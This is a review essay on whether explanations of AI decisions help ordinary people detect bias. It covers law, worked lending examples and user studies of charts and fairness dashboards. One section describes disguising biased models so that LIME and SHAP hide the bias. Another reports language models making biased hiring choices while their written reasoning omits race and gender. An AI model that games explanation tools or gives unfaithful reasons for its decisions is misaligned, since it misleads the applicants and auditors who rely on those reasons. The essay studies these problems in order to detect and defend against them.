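Rozario and Čevora (2023), in *Explainable AI does not provide the explanations end-users are asking for*, think companies should earn users' trust by rigorously testing their systems instead of explaining them. The two work for Arca Blanca, a London consultancy, and their paper is an argument with a few anecdotes from client projects, not a study. Their main comparison is with medicine, where patients take some drugs because trials have shown they work, even though nobody knows exactly how.

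Testing is largely the right way to check for differences between groups. A test on 5,000 women and 5,000 men measures the difference directly, and people can understand the result without understanding the model. Nahar and colleagues report that end-users care less about technical explanations than about whether a model is involved, what data it uses and whether a third party has audited it.

Rozario and Čevora also point out that explanation methods often disagree about the same model. A developer can try several and publish the one that makes a biased model look fair, a practice known as fairwashing. Explanations can mislead even when the developer is honest. Some of the consultancy's clients preferred the simplified explanation to the more accurate model behind it, apparently because the explanation fitted what they already believed.

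But validation can fail in AI, as it can in medicine. A rigorous trial can still leave out the comparison that matters to a particular patient, such as the woman in Vancouver who worried about the lack of research on women. Similarly, a developer willing to pick a flattering explanation can also pick a flattering fairness metric, or compare men with women and young people with old people without checking the results for older women.

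Validation also doesn't help with some individual complaints. Suppose a bank has recorded someone else's default under an applicant's name. The applicant couldn't discover this from an approval ratio, even one of exactly 1, but would see the mistake in a list of reasons for the decision. Explanations are also a more natural way than validation to find out that a court's risk score counts the convictions of a defendant's relatives.

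Rozario and Čevora make a good case for validation as the main way to detect differences between groups, but a weak case that it removes the need for explanations. Their proposal also depends on outsiders being able to repeat the tests, so they want developers to be transparent. They define a perfectly transparent system as one whose code and training data are all public. Few companies would agree to that. Giving an auditor confidential access is more realistic, but the public would then have to trust the auditor.

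### What the law requires

Several laws give people a right to some explanation of a decision about them. The EU's data-protection regulation, the GDPR, requires "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that one of the GDPR's recitals also mentions a right to an explanation of the decision reached. Recitals help courts interpret a law but do not create rights by themselves.

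*Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) points out that the GDPR's rules on automated decisions apply only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, which is one reason many scholars doubt that a right to explanation would be effective. A bank could avoid the rules by having a loan officer make the final decision. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this loophole in 2023, when it held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it.

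In February 2025 the court said more about what the explanation must contain. A mobile-phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court ruled that she was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Giving her a complex formula would not be enough, but telling her how far different personal data would have changed the result might be. If Dun & Bradstreet claimed that the information was a trade secret, it had to give the information to a court or regulator, which would decide how much she could see.

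This ruling helps people who want to understand a refusal, and it comes close to endorsing counterfactual explanations. But it concerns how the company used one customer's data. She could learn that a higher income would have raised her score without learning anything about how women's scores compare with men's.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. According to Górski, legislators added it late in the drafting. The organisation that uses the system, such as a bank, must provide the explanation, rather than the software company. The right covers most uses the Act lists as high-risk, including credit scoring and hiring, even when the decision isn't fully automated.

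According to *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026), the decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. A refused mortgage could well qualify, but a poor film recommendation would not.

In practice the right starts on 2 December 2027, the new date that the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) set for these high-risk systems. Lawyers may disagree about whether it applies before then. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas' summary, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the delay covers the first three sections of the Act's third chapter, and Article 86, which contains the right, is in a different chapter. But those sections include the rules that classify systems as high-risk, and without them the right has little to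 apply to. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* also concludes that the right's practical reach depends on the later date.

In the United States, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant the specific principal reasons or explain how to request them. The lender can't just say that the applicant's score was too low. Reason codes come from this requirement, and official guidance suggests that listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help. The lender must also state in the notice that the law forbids credit discrimination and name the agency that enforces it. Applicants therefore learn where to complain about bias, but they get no figures that would show whether the lender discriminated.

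None of these rules obliges an organisation to include a comparison between groups in its explanation to an individual, so a lender could comply with all of them and still never tell an applicant how it treats people like her. *The Case Against Explainability* (2023) argues more broadly that explanations for end-users can't do what the law expects of reasons, which includes making decisions more just and helping people exercise their procedural rights.

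The AI Act requires the developer of a high-risk system to give instructions to the organisations that use it. Where appropriate, these should include how well the system performs for particular groups. A bank may therefore learn that a credit model is less accurate for young applicants, but Article 86 doesn't clearly oblige it to tell applicants.

New York City requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to have an independent auditor compare selection rates by sex and by race or ethnicity every year, and to publish a summary. Rejected applicants can read the summary without asking for an explanation of their own rejections.

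## Whether common explanation methods can show bias to a non-expert

Most products explain single decisions and leave out results for groups. This omission matters less when the reasons for one decision are enough to expose a bias, which they can sometimes be, depending on how the bias gets into the system. This is easy to check with an invented lender that uses a very simple scoring rule.

### A lender with no data on ethnicity

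The lender gives applicants 50 points for a high income or 30 for a low one, plus 20 points if they live in district A and none if they live in district B. Anyone with at least 60 points gets the loan. The applicants come from two equally large ethnic groups, the Greens and the Blues. High and low incomes are equally common in both groups and both districts, but 80% of Greens live in A and 80% of Blues live in B.

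Only high-income people in district A reach the cut-off, with 50 + 20 = 70 points. The lender therefore approves 80% × 50% = 40% of Greens and 20% × 50% = 10% of Blues, a Blue-to-Green ratio of 0.25. The lender has no data on ethnicity, but district is a proxy for it.

A Blue woman with a high income who lives in district B has 50 points, so the lender refuses her. The average applicant also has 50 points, 40 for income and 10 for district. Feature attribution compares her with that average and gives income +10 and district −10. This explanation is accurate and correctly identifies district as the reason she was refused. But it doesn't mention ethnicity, and a Green neighbour with the same income would get the same explanation.

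She may know that most people in B are Blue and suspect that district is a proxy for group, as the Austrian counsellor did with place of residence. But she can't confirm this from the explanation, because it would still be +10 and −10 if Greens and Blues were spread evenly over the two districts, in which case the lender would approve 25% of each group.

A counterfactual explanation would show more directly that the lender would have approved her if she had lived in A. No increase in income would have helped, because she already has the maximum points for it. But products usually suggest only changes the applicant could reasonably make. If the lender's software rules out moving house, it can't suggest any change that would get her approved.

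She could also ask what would have happened to a Green applicant who was otherwise identical to her. That applicant would have received the same 50 points and the same refusal. This correctly shows that the lender doesn't use ethnicity directly, and it could be very reassuring to someone who hadn't thought about districts.

A table of results by group would show the gap immediately. This one assumes 1,000 applicants from each group.

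| | Greens | Blues |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 400 | 100 |
| Approval rate | 40% | 10% |
| Approval rate among people with a high income | 80% | 20% |
| Approval rate among people with a low income | 0% | 0% |

The row for high incomes rules out the defence that Blues earn less. But the table doesn't show what causes the gap, because it leaves out the districts. If it included them, the lender could argue that it treats Greens and Blues alike within each district, since it approves half of each group in A and nobody in B.

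Whether anyone has reason to object then depends on why living in B lowers an applicant's score by 20 points. The lender has an argument if people in B default more often than people in A with the same income, but not if it has merely copied the habits of earlier loan officers. The applicant would need the table to learn that there is a gap, the explanation to learn that district causes it, and a justification from the lender to judge whether it is acceptable.

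### When a protected attribute gets no weight

In *A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI*, Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues (2023) examined the claims of 175 articles that link explanations to fairness, and found work that treats a low weight for a protected attribute as a guarantee of equal approval rates. The invented lender is a counterexample. If its software included ethnicity as an input but gave it no points, feature attribution would give ethnicity exactly 0, and the ratio would still be 0.25.

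Deck and colleagues call the problem redundant encoding, because other inputs already contain the information. LIME and SHAP don't take such correlations into account.

The inference also fails in the other direction. Suppose the lender gives every Blue applicant 10 extra points. All Blues in A and high-income Blues in B now reach 60, so the Blue approval rate rises from 10% to 60%. The Green rate stays at 40%, so the ratio of the lower rate to the higher is 0.67. Feature attribution would now show ethnicity affecting every score. Someone who checked explanations only for ethnicity would object to this lender but pass the original one, whose approval rates were further apart, with a ratio of 0.25.

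Many people would object to the extra points anyway, because they think a lender should never use ethnicity. Deck and colleagues think using a protected attribute can sometimes be fairer. They give the example of university admissions, where students with money can pay for training and retake a standardised test, so the same score may predict different results for different groups.

They also complain that many of the claims are vague about which kind of fairness an explanation is supposed to bring, and to whom. They want researchers to treat explanations as one tool among many.

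*Explainable AI is Responsible AI* (2023), a review, concludes that explainability strongly supports fairness. It cites a study of models that predicted whether young offenders would reoffend. LIME showed that the models relied largely on static variables, meaning facts about a person that don't change, and the review calls the explanations essential to revealing the bias. This is decent evidence that feature attribution can help researchers who have many cases and know which inputs ought to worry them, but a refused applicant has only one case and may lack that knowledge.

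Explanations can also be less useful to one group than to another. Most of the Greens the lender refuses live in A and have a low income, so two-thirds of them could get a loan just by earning more. Only one in nine of the refused Blues could do the same; the rest would have to move. Every refused applicant might get an accurate counterfactual explanation, but only someone who compared the explanations would notice the pattern. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* argues that the fairness of explanations should be its own field, because earlier surveys treated it as part of either fair outcomes or good explanations.

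### People who noticed a bias and followed it anyway

*The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Goyal, Baumler and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment that compared direct bias with bias through a proxy. The 350 participants, recruited in the United States through Prolific, predicted whether applicants for small loans would repay on time.

The researchers took real loans from the lending website Prosper and gave each borrower an invented gender. They arranged the data so that women repaid on time less often than men, then trained biased models on that data. One kind of model used the borrower's gender. The other used an invented university, which was a proxy for gender because some of the universities were women's colleges.

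Each participant first judged ten applicants, five women and five men, and saw the AI's prediction for each. The AI predicted that two of the women and three of the men would repay on time. A difference of one person is too small to notice by counting, so participants could only recognise the bias from the inputs. Some also saw a bar chart of how much each input contributed to the prediction.

The table shows the difference the chart made.

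| Measure | Model used gender (119 people) | Model used university (231 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement that the AI was fair across genders, on a five-point scale | −0.89 | No clear change |
| Share who gave unfairness to one gender as a reason for disagreeing with the AI | +33 percentage points | No clear change |
| Share of women whom participants expected to repay on time | −13 percentage points | −7 percentage points |
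| Women's acceptance rate divided by men's | −0.13 | −0.10 |

A bar labelled "gender" helped people recognise the bias, but a bar labelled "university" didn't. Participants' comments suggest this was because those who saw the chart tended to adopt the model's rating of a college. One of them wrote that an applicant from a women's college "didn't go to a good college". People without the chart relied more on their own idea of which colleges were good.

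The chart made people's decisions less equal in both versions, even though in the gender version it also made them more likely to say that the AI was unfair. Goyal and colleagues suggest that explanations may help people rationalise an unfair prediction rather than challenge it. Participants' decisions were still fairer than the AI's, with or without the chart.

The chart also seemed to raise participants' accuracy, by 4 percentage points in the gender version and 2 in the university version. But the researchers had invented the link between gender and repayment, so anyone who copied the model's bias would have looked more accurate. A real lender whose records reflect past discrimination could be misled in the same way.

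After the first ten applicants, the researchers told participants that the AI had accepted women at less than four-fifths of the rate for men. In the university version, some participants also learned which colleges mostly women attend. Everyone then judged ten more applicants.

When people had the chart and learned about both the bias and the colleges, their fairness rating fell by 0.66 and the ratio of women's to men's acceptance rose by 0.16. Without the chart, the same information lowered the rating by 0.42 but didn't clearly change the ratio. People seem to need the chart to act on a warning about a proxy, presumably because it shows which predictions to overrule.

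People who had both the chart and the warning did not make more equal decisions than people who had neither, so the warning seems mainly to have undone the chart's harm.

Some participants couldn't use the warning or didn't want to. One had been told about the bias but not about the colleges. This participant thought Bryn Mawr was a women's college but didn't "quite know how to discern that from these charts". Another wrote that "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to". Participants who trusted AI more were less likely to recognise the bias in the university version.

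None of these participants was applying for a loan. A woman who had attended Bryn Mawr and been denied a loan would probably look more closely at the chart's bar for university. She would also see only her own chart, while the participants who had charts saw 20.

### The same model in different charts

Chart design also affects what people notice. In *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025) showed a model's loan recommendations to 818 people, most of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning. The model used age, education, occupation, working hours and sex. In a test set, it recommended loans for 24% of men and 1.4% of women.

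Participants saw seven scenarios. In one, a man and a woman differed only in their sex, and only one of them got the loan. In the first part of the study, 438 people each saw one of six kinds of chart. The table gives their average scores, with higher scores meaning more understanding, perceived bias or trust.

| Chart | What it shows | Understanding | Perceived bias | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
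| LIME | A bar for each input and the probability of each outcome | 41.2 | 14.2 | 50.2 |
| SHAP waterfall | Arrows leading step by step from a base value to the prediction | 39.7 | 12.6 | 52.0 |
| SHAP force | The same contributions in a single bar | 38.7 | 15.0 | 45.8 |
| ELI5 | A coloured table of contributions | 36.3 | 13.9 | 51.4 |
| Ceteris-paribus profile | A graph for each input of how changing it would change the output | 23.9 | 10.5 | 58.3 |
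| Anchors | If-then rules with examples | 23.0 | 11.9 | 53.9 |

Kaufman and colleagues found that people who understood the model better trusted it less, and that perceived bias accounted for nearly all of this link. Explanations of a biased model ought to lower trust in this way. But people who saw the single-bar SHAP chart perceived more bias and trusted the model less than people who saw the other SHAP chart, even though both charts show the same contributions. Chance may explain some of that difference.

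The ceteris-paribus graphs did worst at revealing bias. People had to work out each input's importance from the shape of its graph, and many evidently couldn't. These graphs closely resemble the "feature shape" graphs that one participant in Vancouver asked for.

The researchers then ran three experiments, each changing one thing. They report the effects as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

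When the first experiment added numbers to the ceteris-paribus graphs to show how much each input had contributed, understanding rose by 0.68, perceived bias rose by 0.22 and trust fell by 0.26. The numbers are easy to add, so a developer who wants people to find bias has little reason to leave them out.

In the second, one group of participants saw the biased model and another saw a model trained to approve men and women, and older and younger people, at nearly equal rates. Both groups had a chart designed to be easy to understand. People who saw the fairer model perceived less bias, but the difference was only 0.33, which is small given that the original model had approved men about 17 times as often as women.

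The third experiment kept the biased model and changed only the chart. People who saw a more complicated chart perceived less bias (by 0.27) and trusted the model more (by 0.20), although they understood it almost equally well. A company could therefore make a biased model look fairer without changing the model or publishing anything false.

People's own interests seemed to affect how much bias they perceived even more than the chart did. In the first part of the study, participants who expected the model to give them a loan, or who agreed that it would be right to refuse them, perceived much less bias (by 0.98). This wasn't a controlled comparison, and people who think a model is fair may also expect more from it. Still, the result fits the interviews in Taiwan, where one engineer said he would keep using a biased system that benefited him.

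The measure of perceived bias is rather broad because it includes disagreement with the statement that the model uses all the inputs it should. A participant who only thought the lender should check credit history would have counted as perceiving bias. Some participants also thought the fairer model was discriminatory because sex or age was among the inputs listed. All 19 non-binary participants called whichever model they saw discriminatory.

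Sex was visible in every chart, so the study tests whether people recognise direct bias. Given the results for universities in the Prosper experiment, a better chart alone is unlikely to reveal a proxy.

### Models built to look fair

The charts in these experiments were honest. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) showed that a dishonest developer could make such charts badly wrong. The researchers built models that decided purely by race or gender, and disguised them so that LIME and SHAP would attribute the decisions to something harmless. They tested this on data about criminal defendants, crime in American communities and German credit applicants.

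LIME ranked a harmless input first for every test case in the first two datasets and for 91% of the credit applicants. The disguise also fooled SHAP in most cases, though less often when it used two harmless inputs instead of one. In one defendant's LIME explanation, the weight for race went from −0.42 to 0, although race alone had decided the outcome.

Both methods explain a model by testing it on artificial cases, which the model can treat differently from real people. A table of the original model's decisions about real defendants would have exposed its bias immediately, because it labelled all African-American defendants, and no others, high-risk. Hiding the bias from SHAP also changed some decisions. The versions that fooled it matched the original biased models in only 75% to 91% of cases.

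Researchers have since looked for defences, and *SHLIME* (2025) attempts to protect both methods against this attack. Deck and colleagues mention other methods that are supposedly harder to fool, but think researchers still need to establish how reliable they are. Even a good defence would be of limited use to a refused applicant, who can't tell which method produced her explanation or whether anyone has tampered with the model.

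Few lenders would need to go this far. Deck and colleagues point out that a developer can often choose between several acceptable models with different explanations, which gives the developer another opportunity for fairwashing.

### Problems nobody has thought of

A developer can also be honest but not know that a model relies on the wrong input. Researchers call an input spurious if it predicts the answer in the training data but has no meaningful connection to it. For example, a model might estimate a child's age from an X-ray by recognising a hospital's tag in the corner, because that hospital happened to supply the X-rays of younger children.

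Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, deliberately trained image models on data with spurious signals. They added a tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to one class of training images and checked that the resulting models relied on it. They then applied three kinds of explanation: one that highlights parts of the image, one that measures how much a named concept matters, and one that lists the training images that most influenced the result.

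When the researchers knew what to look for, the methods could usually reveal a tag or stripes but did poorly with the blur. When they examined only ordinary images without the added cue, the explanations gave no reliable sign that anything was wrong. The highlighting also produced false alarms, because it often marked a tag that the model wasn't using.

The team then asked 200 people whether they would recommend a model that recognises dog breeds, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half the participants had trained a model themselves, so they were more expert than most loan applicants. The team warned some participants about possible spurious cues.

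Without a warning, people who saw an explanation of a faulty model gave it a median rating of 3, compared with 4 for people who saw no explanation. The explanations seem to have made them hesitate, but not reject the model. With a warning, only participants whose explanations showed the importance of named concepts rejected the model, giving it a median rating of 2.

A later paper, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), disputes part of this. It proposes a way to score how well different kinds of explanation reveal a spurious cue that the user doesn't know about, and concludes that some may be effective. A high score would mean that the explanations contain information about the cue, but not that a person without training would find it.

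An unknown proxy is hard to detect for similar reasons, although these are image models and a blurred background is not a protected attribute. Participants in the Prosper experiment were much better at recognising a proxy once someone had told them about it. A tool that measures named concepts can only help with concepts that somebody has thought to name. An applicant also can't discover a cue that is absent from her own case.

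### What language models write about their own decisions

Language models can write explanations of their decisions in ordinary sentences, so a reader doesn't have to interpret a chart. But these explanations may omit what changed the decision.

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) asked several models to decide which job applicants to interview. They gave the models real résumés and changed only details that signalled race or gender, such as the name. Every prompt included one of four instructions against discrimination.

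In a simple version of the task, the models showed little bias. When the researchers added realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed between groups by up to 12 percentage points. The differences consistently favoured Black over white candidates and women over men. The researchers suspected that Meta's language about diversity was the cause, but removing it made little difference.

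They then checked the written reasoning of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash in the conditions where these models were biased. They searched it for keywords and had GPT-4o review it. Neither check found any justification that mentioned race or gender.

Claude 4 Sonnet was a harder test because its developer had trained it to reason before answering, and earlier work suggested that such models give more faithful reasons. In one scenario, it selected Black and female candidates for interviews 10 to 11 percentage points more often. For 63 résumés, changing the candidate's race or gender changed the decision, but neither race nor gender appeared in the model's reasoning for any of them.

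A rejected applicant who read the model's reasoning in one of these cases would have found a neutral-sounding justification, with no hint that a different name would have led to an interview. This is strong evidence that race can affect a model's decision without appearing in its stated reasons. These models are all old now, though, and newer ones might behave differently. The instructions against discrimination may also have discouraged any mention of race, since mentioning it would have revealed that the model was breaking them.

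Asking for reasons sometimes changed the decisions. With Meta's company description, three models showed a racial bias of 6 to 9 percentage points when they could answer only yes or no. The bias disappeared when they had to reason first, but returned when they were told to accept only the top 10%. Karvonen and Marks think written reasoning may be more faithful in hard tasks, where a model needs the steps to reach an answer, whereas a model can easily produce a plausible reason for rejecting a résumé.

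Removing names from résumés doesn't solve the problem of bias, because language models can pick up proxies too. The researchers added membership of an alumni network to anonymous résumés, using either a historically Black college, such as Howard, or a mostly white one, such as Georgetown. The models favoured candidates from the historically Black colleges. A college can also signal prestige or region, so this result alone doesn't prove that the models inferred race.

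The models' internal activity provided better evidence. Using a separate set of examples, the researchers found patterns of activity associated with race and gender, then neutralised them while the models ran. This reduced the bias to below 2.5 percentage points in every test, including the one with colleges. The method could be useful to engineers, but it requires access to the model's internal workings, which a job applicant won't have.

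*Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026), which studies subtle social and cultural markers in anonymised résumés, warns that a model's explanation can rationalise a biased decision without exposing its cause. It therefore compares models that must write two or three sentences of explanation before giving a verdict or score with models that give only the verdict or score.

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) describes software that searches for influences that a model's reasoning leaves out, in decisions about hiring, loans and university admission. The software changes one feature of an application and compares the decisions before and after. If the feature doesn't matter, changes from yes to no should be about as common as changes from no to yes. A split of 40 to 10 would be very unlikely to happen by chance. The software then checks the model's reasoning and reports a hidden bias only if the reasoning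 usually doesn't mention the feature.

This separates influences a reader could have discovered from those only a test would reveal. It needs many pairs of applications (2,500 for the loan data), so a bank or an auditor could run it but a refused applicant couldn't.

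## Tools designed to let non-experts find bias

Ordinary explanations rarely expose a proxy, so an alternative is to show people the results for each group. Data scientists already have software for this, such as Fairlearn. A few research teams have built similar tools for people who can't program, but only some have tested whether those people find bias with them.

### A dashboard for recruiters and job seekers

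*Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias* (Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes FairAware, a dashboard that shows how a job-matching algorithm treats different groups of candidates. The researchers designed it through regular meetings with a company of more than 15,000 employees, and interviewed inclusion experts, human-resources (HR) staff and a job seeker. The people they consulted repeatedly asked to run their own queries, so users can choose their own age ranges or combine two characteristics, for example to see results for women under 34. To protect privacy, the dashboard shows results only for groups, not individuals, and hides results for very small groups.

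The algorithm suggests vacancies to candidates whose skills match. It doesn't rank or reject anyone, so bias here means that some groups hear about fewer jobs. The dashboard measures this in four ways.

| Name in FairAware | What it measures | Value if there is no bias |
|---|---|---|
| Group balance | How often a group gets a suggestion, compared with the average | No difference |
| Impact ratio | The group's suggestion rate divided by that of the best-treated group | 1 (below 0.8 is a common warning sign) |
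| Consistency | How many of the most similar candidates got the same answer | All of them |
| What-if fairness | How many candidates would get a different answer if, say, their record said "male" instead of "female" | None |

FairAware combines the four into an overall fairness score, and users set the weight of each. The home page lists the three groups with the worst scores. Another page has a diagram showing how characteristics such as age and work experience relate to each other and to how well candidates fit the vacancies.

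The researchers invented 10,000 candidates and planted biases that HR employees had described in interviews, so they knew which groups a good tool should flag. Women had two fewer skills on average, as did people aged 54 and over, and people who didn't speak the local language were slightly less likely to have a higher level of education.

In an online test, 35 HR employees and 35 job seekers used the dashboard. Each participant chose a characteristic they considered important and named the group that suffered the most bias. Of the 70, 42 answered correctly. Fourteen gave unclear answers, typically "gender" instead of "women", and the other 14 were wrong. HR employees did no better than job seekers.

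Participants who spent longer on the task were more likely to succeed. Their understanding of the dashboard, their confidence and how demanding they found the work didn't predict success. Verheyden and colleagues conclude that people need more time with such tools. This is plausible, but the researchers didn't assign participants different amounts of time. Careful people may simply take longer and succeed more often, in which case giving less careful people more time might not help.

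We also can't tell how much the dashboard contributed, because the study had no comparison group without it. The planted biases were familiar, so a participant who chose gender could have guessed "women" without looking at the numbers. A harder test would include a bias few people expect, such as one against candidates with master's degrees.

### Finding the group without finding the cause

Verheyden and colleagues tested participants' understanding with nine mostly open-ended questions, such as what an impact ratio of 0.75 means. The median score was 39.6% after the tutorial and 43.2% after participants had used the dashboard for about 17 minutes. The improvement was statistically significant but small, and some of it may have come from practice, since the questions were the same both times.

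People could succeed at the task with such low scores because the dashboard calculates a score for every group and marks bad values with traffic-light colours. The user only has to pick out the group with the worst score, which is much easier than finding out why that group does badly.

Suppose the dashboard shows that women get the fewest suggestions. A user might conclude that the algorithm scores women lower because of their sex, and ask the developer to delete sex from the data. That would not change the suggestions, because the algorithm matches people on skills alone and women's records list fewer skills. For the same reason, a what-if test that changed only a person's recorded sex would show no problem.

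No fairness metric can determine the right remedy, because it depends on why the records differ. Women may leave out skills they learned in unpaid work, employers may have given them less training, or the vacancies may ask for skills that the jobs don't need.

FairAware's diagram was meant to help users investigate causes, but only ten participants used it when asked to do so. Sixteen called it the least helpful part of the dashboard and seven called it the most helpful, though only two of those seven had used it to investigate a cause.

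Which group ranks worst depends on settings that users may not understand. A group can get a low overall score because similar members receive different answers, even if the group as a whole gets plenty of suggestions. If the user gives less weight to consistency between similar people, a different group may rank worst.

Participants were also poor judges of their own understanding. How well they thought they understood the dashboard correlated only weakly with their test scores (0.26, where 1 is a perfect correlation) and more strongly with how familiar they said they were with fairness metrics (0.51).

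Fairness metrics are easy to get backwards, even for specialists writing about how people misunderstand them. By Verheyden and colleagues' own definition, a high impact ratio means that the groups get similar results. Yet they say that a high ratio is a sign of unfairness, and warn that someone could mislead a group discussion by reading it the other way. It would be understandable for a job seeker to make the same mistake after a nine-minute tutorial.

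### A warning about bias beside each decision

FairAware is for inspecting a system as a whole. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) instead showed people a system's bias while they were making decisions. The researchers asked 48 Americans without relevant expertise to grant or deny parole. The participants included equal numbers of Black men, Black women, white men and white women.

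The parole candidates came from real records of people arrested in Florida, which also show who went on to reoffend. To remove any link between race, sex and criminal history, the researchers repeated each history for Black men, Black women, white men and white women, and added photographs of unrelated people.

Each participant made some decisions alone, some with an AI's recommendation, and some with both a recommendation and a chart of the AI's ethnic bias. The chart showed how large the bias was, which group it harmed and how much each input contributed to it. The order of the three conditions varied between participants.

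The researchers simulated both the AI's advice and the bias charts. They made half the recommendations right and half wrong, and generated the bias values with random numbers. Half the charts showed high bias and half low, regardless of whether the advice was any good. This let the researchers study people's reactions without the quality of a particular AI affecting the results, but even someone who read every chart perfectly couldn't have used the charts to tell good advice from bad.

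The table gives the main results. A correct decision meant denying parole to someone who later reoffended or granting it to someone who didn't. The gaps are the average differences, in percentage points, between a participant's accuracy for the two groups. The last row gives the calculated gap that chance alone would produce for an unbiased person who is right 60% of the time.

| | Alone | With AI advice | With advice and bias chart |
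|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions per person | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Correct decisions | 60.2% | 59.4% | 59.8% |
| Share of denials that were correct | 45.3% | 53.5% | 62.8% |
| Accuracy gap between Black and white candidates | 26.6 | 16.7 | 11.1 |
| Accuracy gap between men and women | 24.5 | 17.2 | 11.0 |
| Gap expected from chance | about 27 | about 19 | about 14 |

Overall accuracy hardly changed, but the accuracy gaps more than halved between the first condition and the third, and most of the other fairness measures improved. Daish and colleagues conclude that the chart made people's decisions significantly fairer than those they made alone.

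The study doesn't establish this, because people made four times as many decisions with the chart as they did alone. When someone judges four Black and four white candidates, one extra mistake lowers accuracy for that group by 25 points. With 16 of each, it lowers it by about 6. The accuracy gaps between the groups therefore shrink as the number of decisions grows, even if nobody becomes fairer, and the gaps in the study were no larger than chance would produce.

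Daish and colleagues considered this problem. They ran a simulation before the study and report that the different numbers of questions had no significant effect. But chance would also explain why the gaps between men and women shrank even though the chart mentioned only ethnicity, a result the researchers found puzzling.

The improvement in denials is doubtful for a similar reason. Half the candidates were reoffenders, so if people were right 60% of the time, more than half of their denials must have been correct. The average per person could be 45% correct only because some people denied parole to very few candidates, which makes their percentages erratic. Having so few denials is more common with eight decisions than with 32.

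The chart also lowered the system's usability score to 65 out of 100, from 73 with advice alone and 76 with neither. Participants correctly identified the amount of bias shown 65% of the time and its direction 60% of the time. Repeating the study with equal numbers of decisions would be easy and worthwhile, especially since the feature-attribution charts in the Prosper loan experiment made people's decisions less equal.

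### Letting people choose what counts as fair

The researchers chose the definition of bias used in the parole chart, but other prototypes let users choose the definition. *Towards Responsible AI* (Nakao, Strappelli and colleagues, 2022) describes one called FairHIL, which the team built while working with loan officers and data scientists at an Italian bank. The loan officers knew a lot about lending but had little formal knowledge of AI.

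In workshops with six data scientists and six loan officers, the data scientists mostly wanted to compare groups. The loan officers agreed that this mattered, but were more interested in whether each applicant got a fair decision, and above all in whether that person could afford the loan. One asked, "Why should I receive a different result if I can afford something?" The officer was objecting to treating a car loan differently from a healthcare loan, which isn't discrimination between groups.

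FairHIL therefore lets users build their own measure. It also shows approval rates for combinations of characteristics, a diagram of possible causes, and pairs of similar applications with different outcomes. In a test with eight loan officers and nine data scientists, four of the officers said they would use the feature for building measures, mainly to calculate affordability. Nakao and colleagues didn't test whether anyone found a bias, because they considered fairness too subjective to have right answers.

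Knowledge of lending can help people find bias, but it can also lead them to explain it away. One officer in the workshops noticed that the bank approved Italian citizens more often than foreigners, and thought this was probably normal because citizens usually earn more. That might be correct, but checking it requires comparing citizens and foreigners who have the same income.

*Towards Involving End-users in Interactive Human-in-the-loop AI Fairness* (2022) describes a related prototype for people with no background in lending or technology. It showed users why a model had made its loan predictions and let them change the weight of each input to correct unfairness. The team designed it in workshops with ordinary users and also looked at whether cultural differences affected how people used it.

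In *EARN Fairness* (short for "explain, ask, review, negotiate"), Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2024) gave people like loan applicants a choice of eight fairness metrics. Each of the 18 participants first explored a credit-rating model alone, with a tool that explained the metrics using pictures and individual cases, and then ranked their top three metrics. Later they met in teams to agree on a choice.

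| Metric | What it asks | First choices |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional statistical parity | Among people with, say, the same type of job, does each group get good ratings equally often? | 7 |
| Counterfactual fairness | Would this person get the same rating if only their age, sex or foreign-worker status were different? | 6 |
| Consistency | Do similar people get the same rating? | 5 |
| Equal opportunity | Among people who deserve a good rating, does each group get one equally often? | 1 |
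| Equalised odds | Is that true, and do undeserved good ratings also go to each group equally often? | 1 |
| Demographic parity | Does each group get good ratings equally often overall? | 0 |

The first choices add up to 20 because two people couldn't decide between counterfactual fairness and consistency. Nobody put demographic parity first, although it is the metric researchers use most. Participants generally wanted to compare people in similar circumstances, much as the loan officers did. One said that mixing people with different types of jobs would introduce another kind of discrimination.

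Both of the most popular metrics can miss a proxy. The hypothetical lender that penalised district B would pass a counterfactual test. It would also pass conditional statistical parity if people compared only applicants from the same district, because the result of that metric depends on which circumstances people agree to hold constant.

Two participants came close to making this argument themselves. One pointed out that age affects credit history and employment, so it isn't fair to compare only people who match on those. The other noticed that the counterfactual test found almost nothing, while results clearly differed between age groups. Neither had a background in AI, which suggests that some laypeople can see a metric's weaknesses after an hour with a good tool.

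Participants also set the largest gap they would tolerate between groups. Their answers averaged about 9 percentage points and ranged from 0 to 30. Luo and colleagues describe the average as stricter than the law and most practice, but that depends on how many people get approved. The American four-fifths rule allows a gap of 12 points if the better-treated group has a 60% approval rate, but only 2 points if that rate is 10%.

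All three teams reached agreement by combining metrics. Two would check groups first, using conditional statistical parity, and then individuals. One member suggested checking individuals when someone complained. The third team would check individuals first and then groups, which it decided after a debate dominated by a few people. Before agreeing, the second team got stuck because it insisted on unanimous votes and nobody would change their mind.

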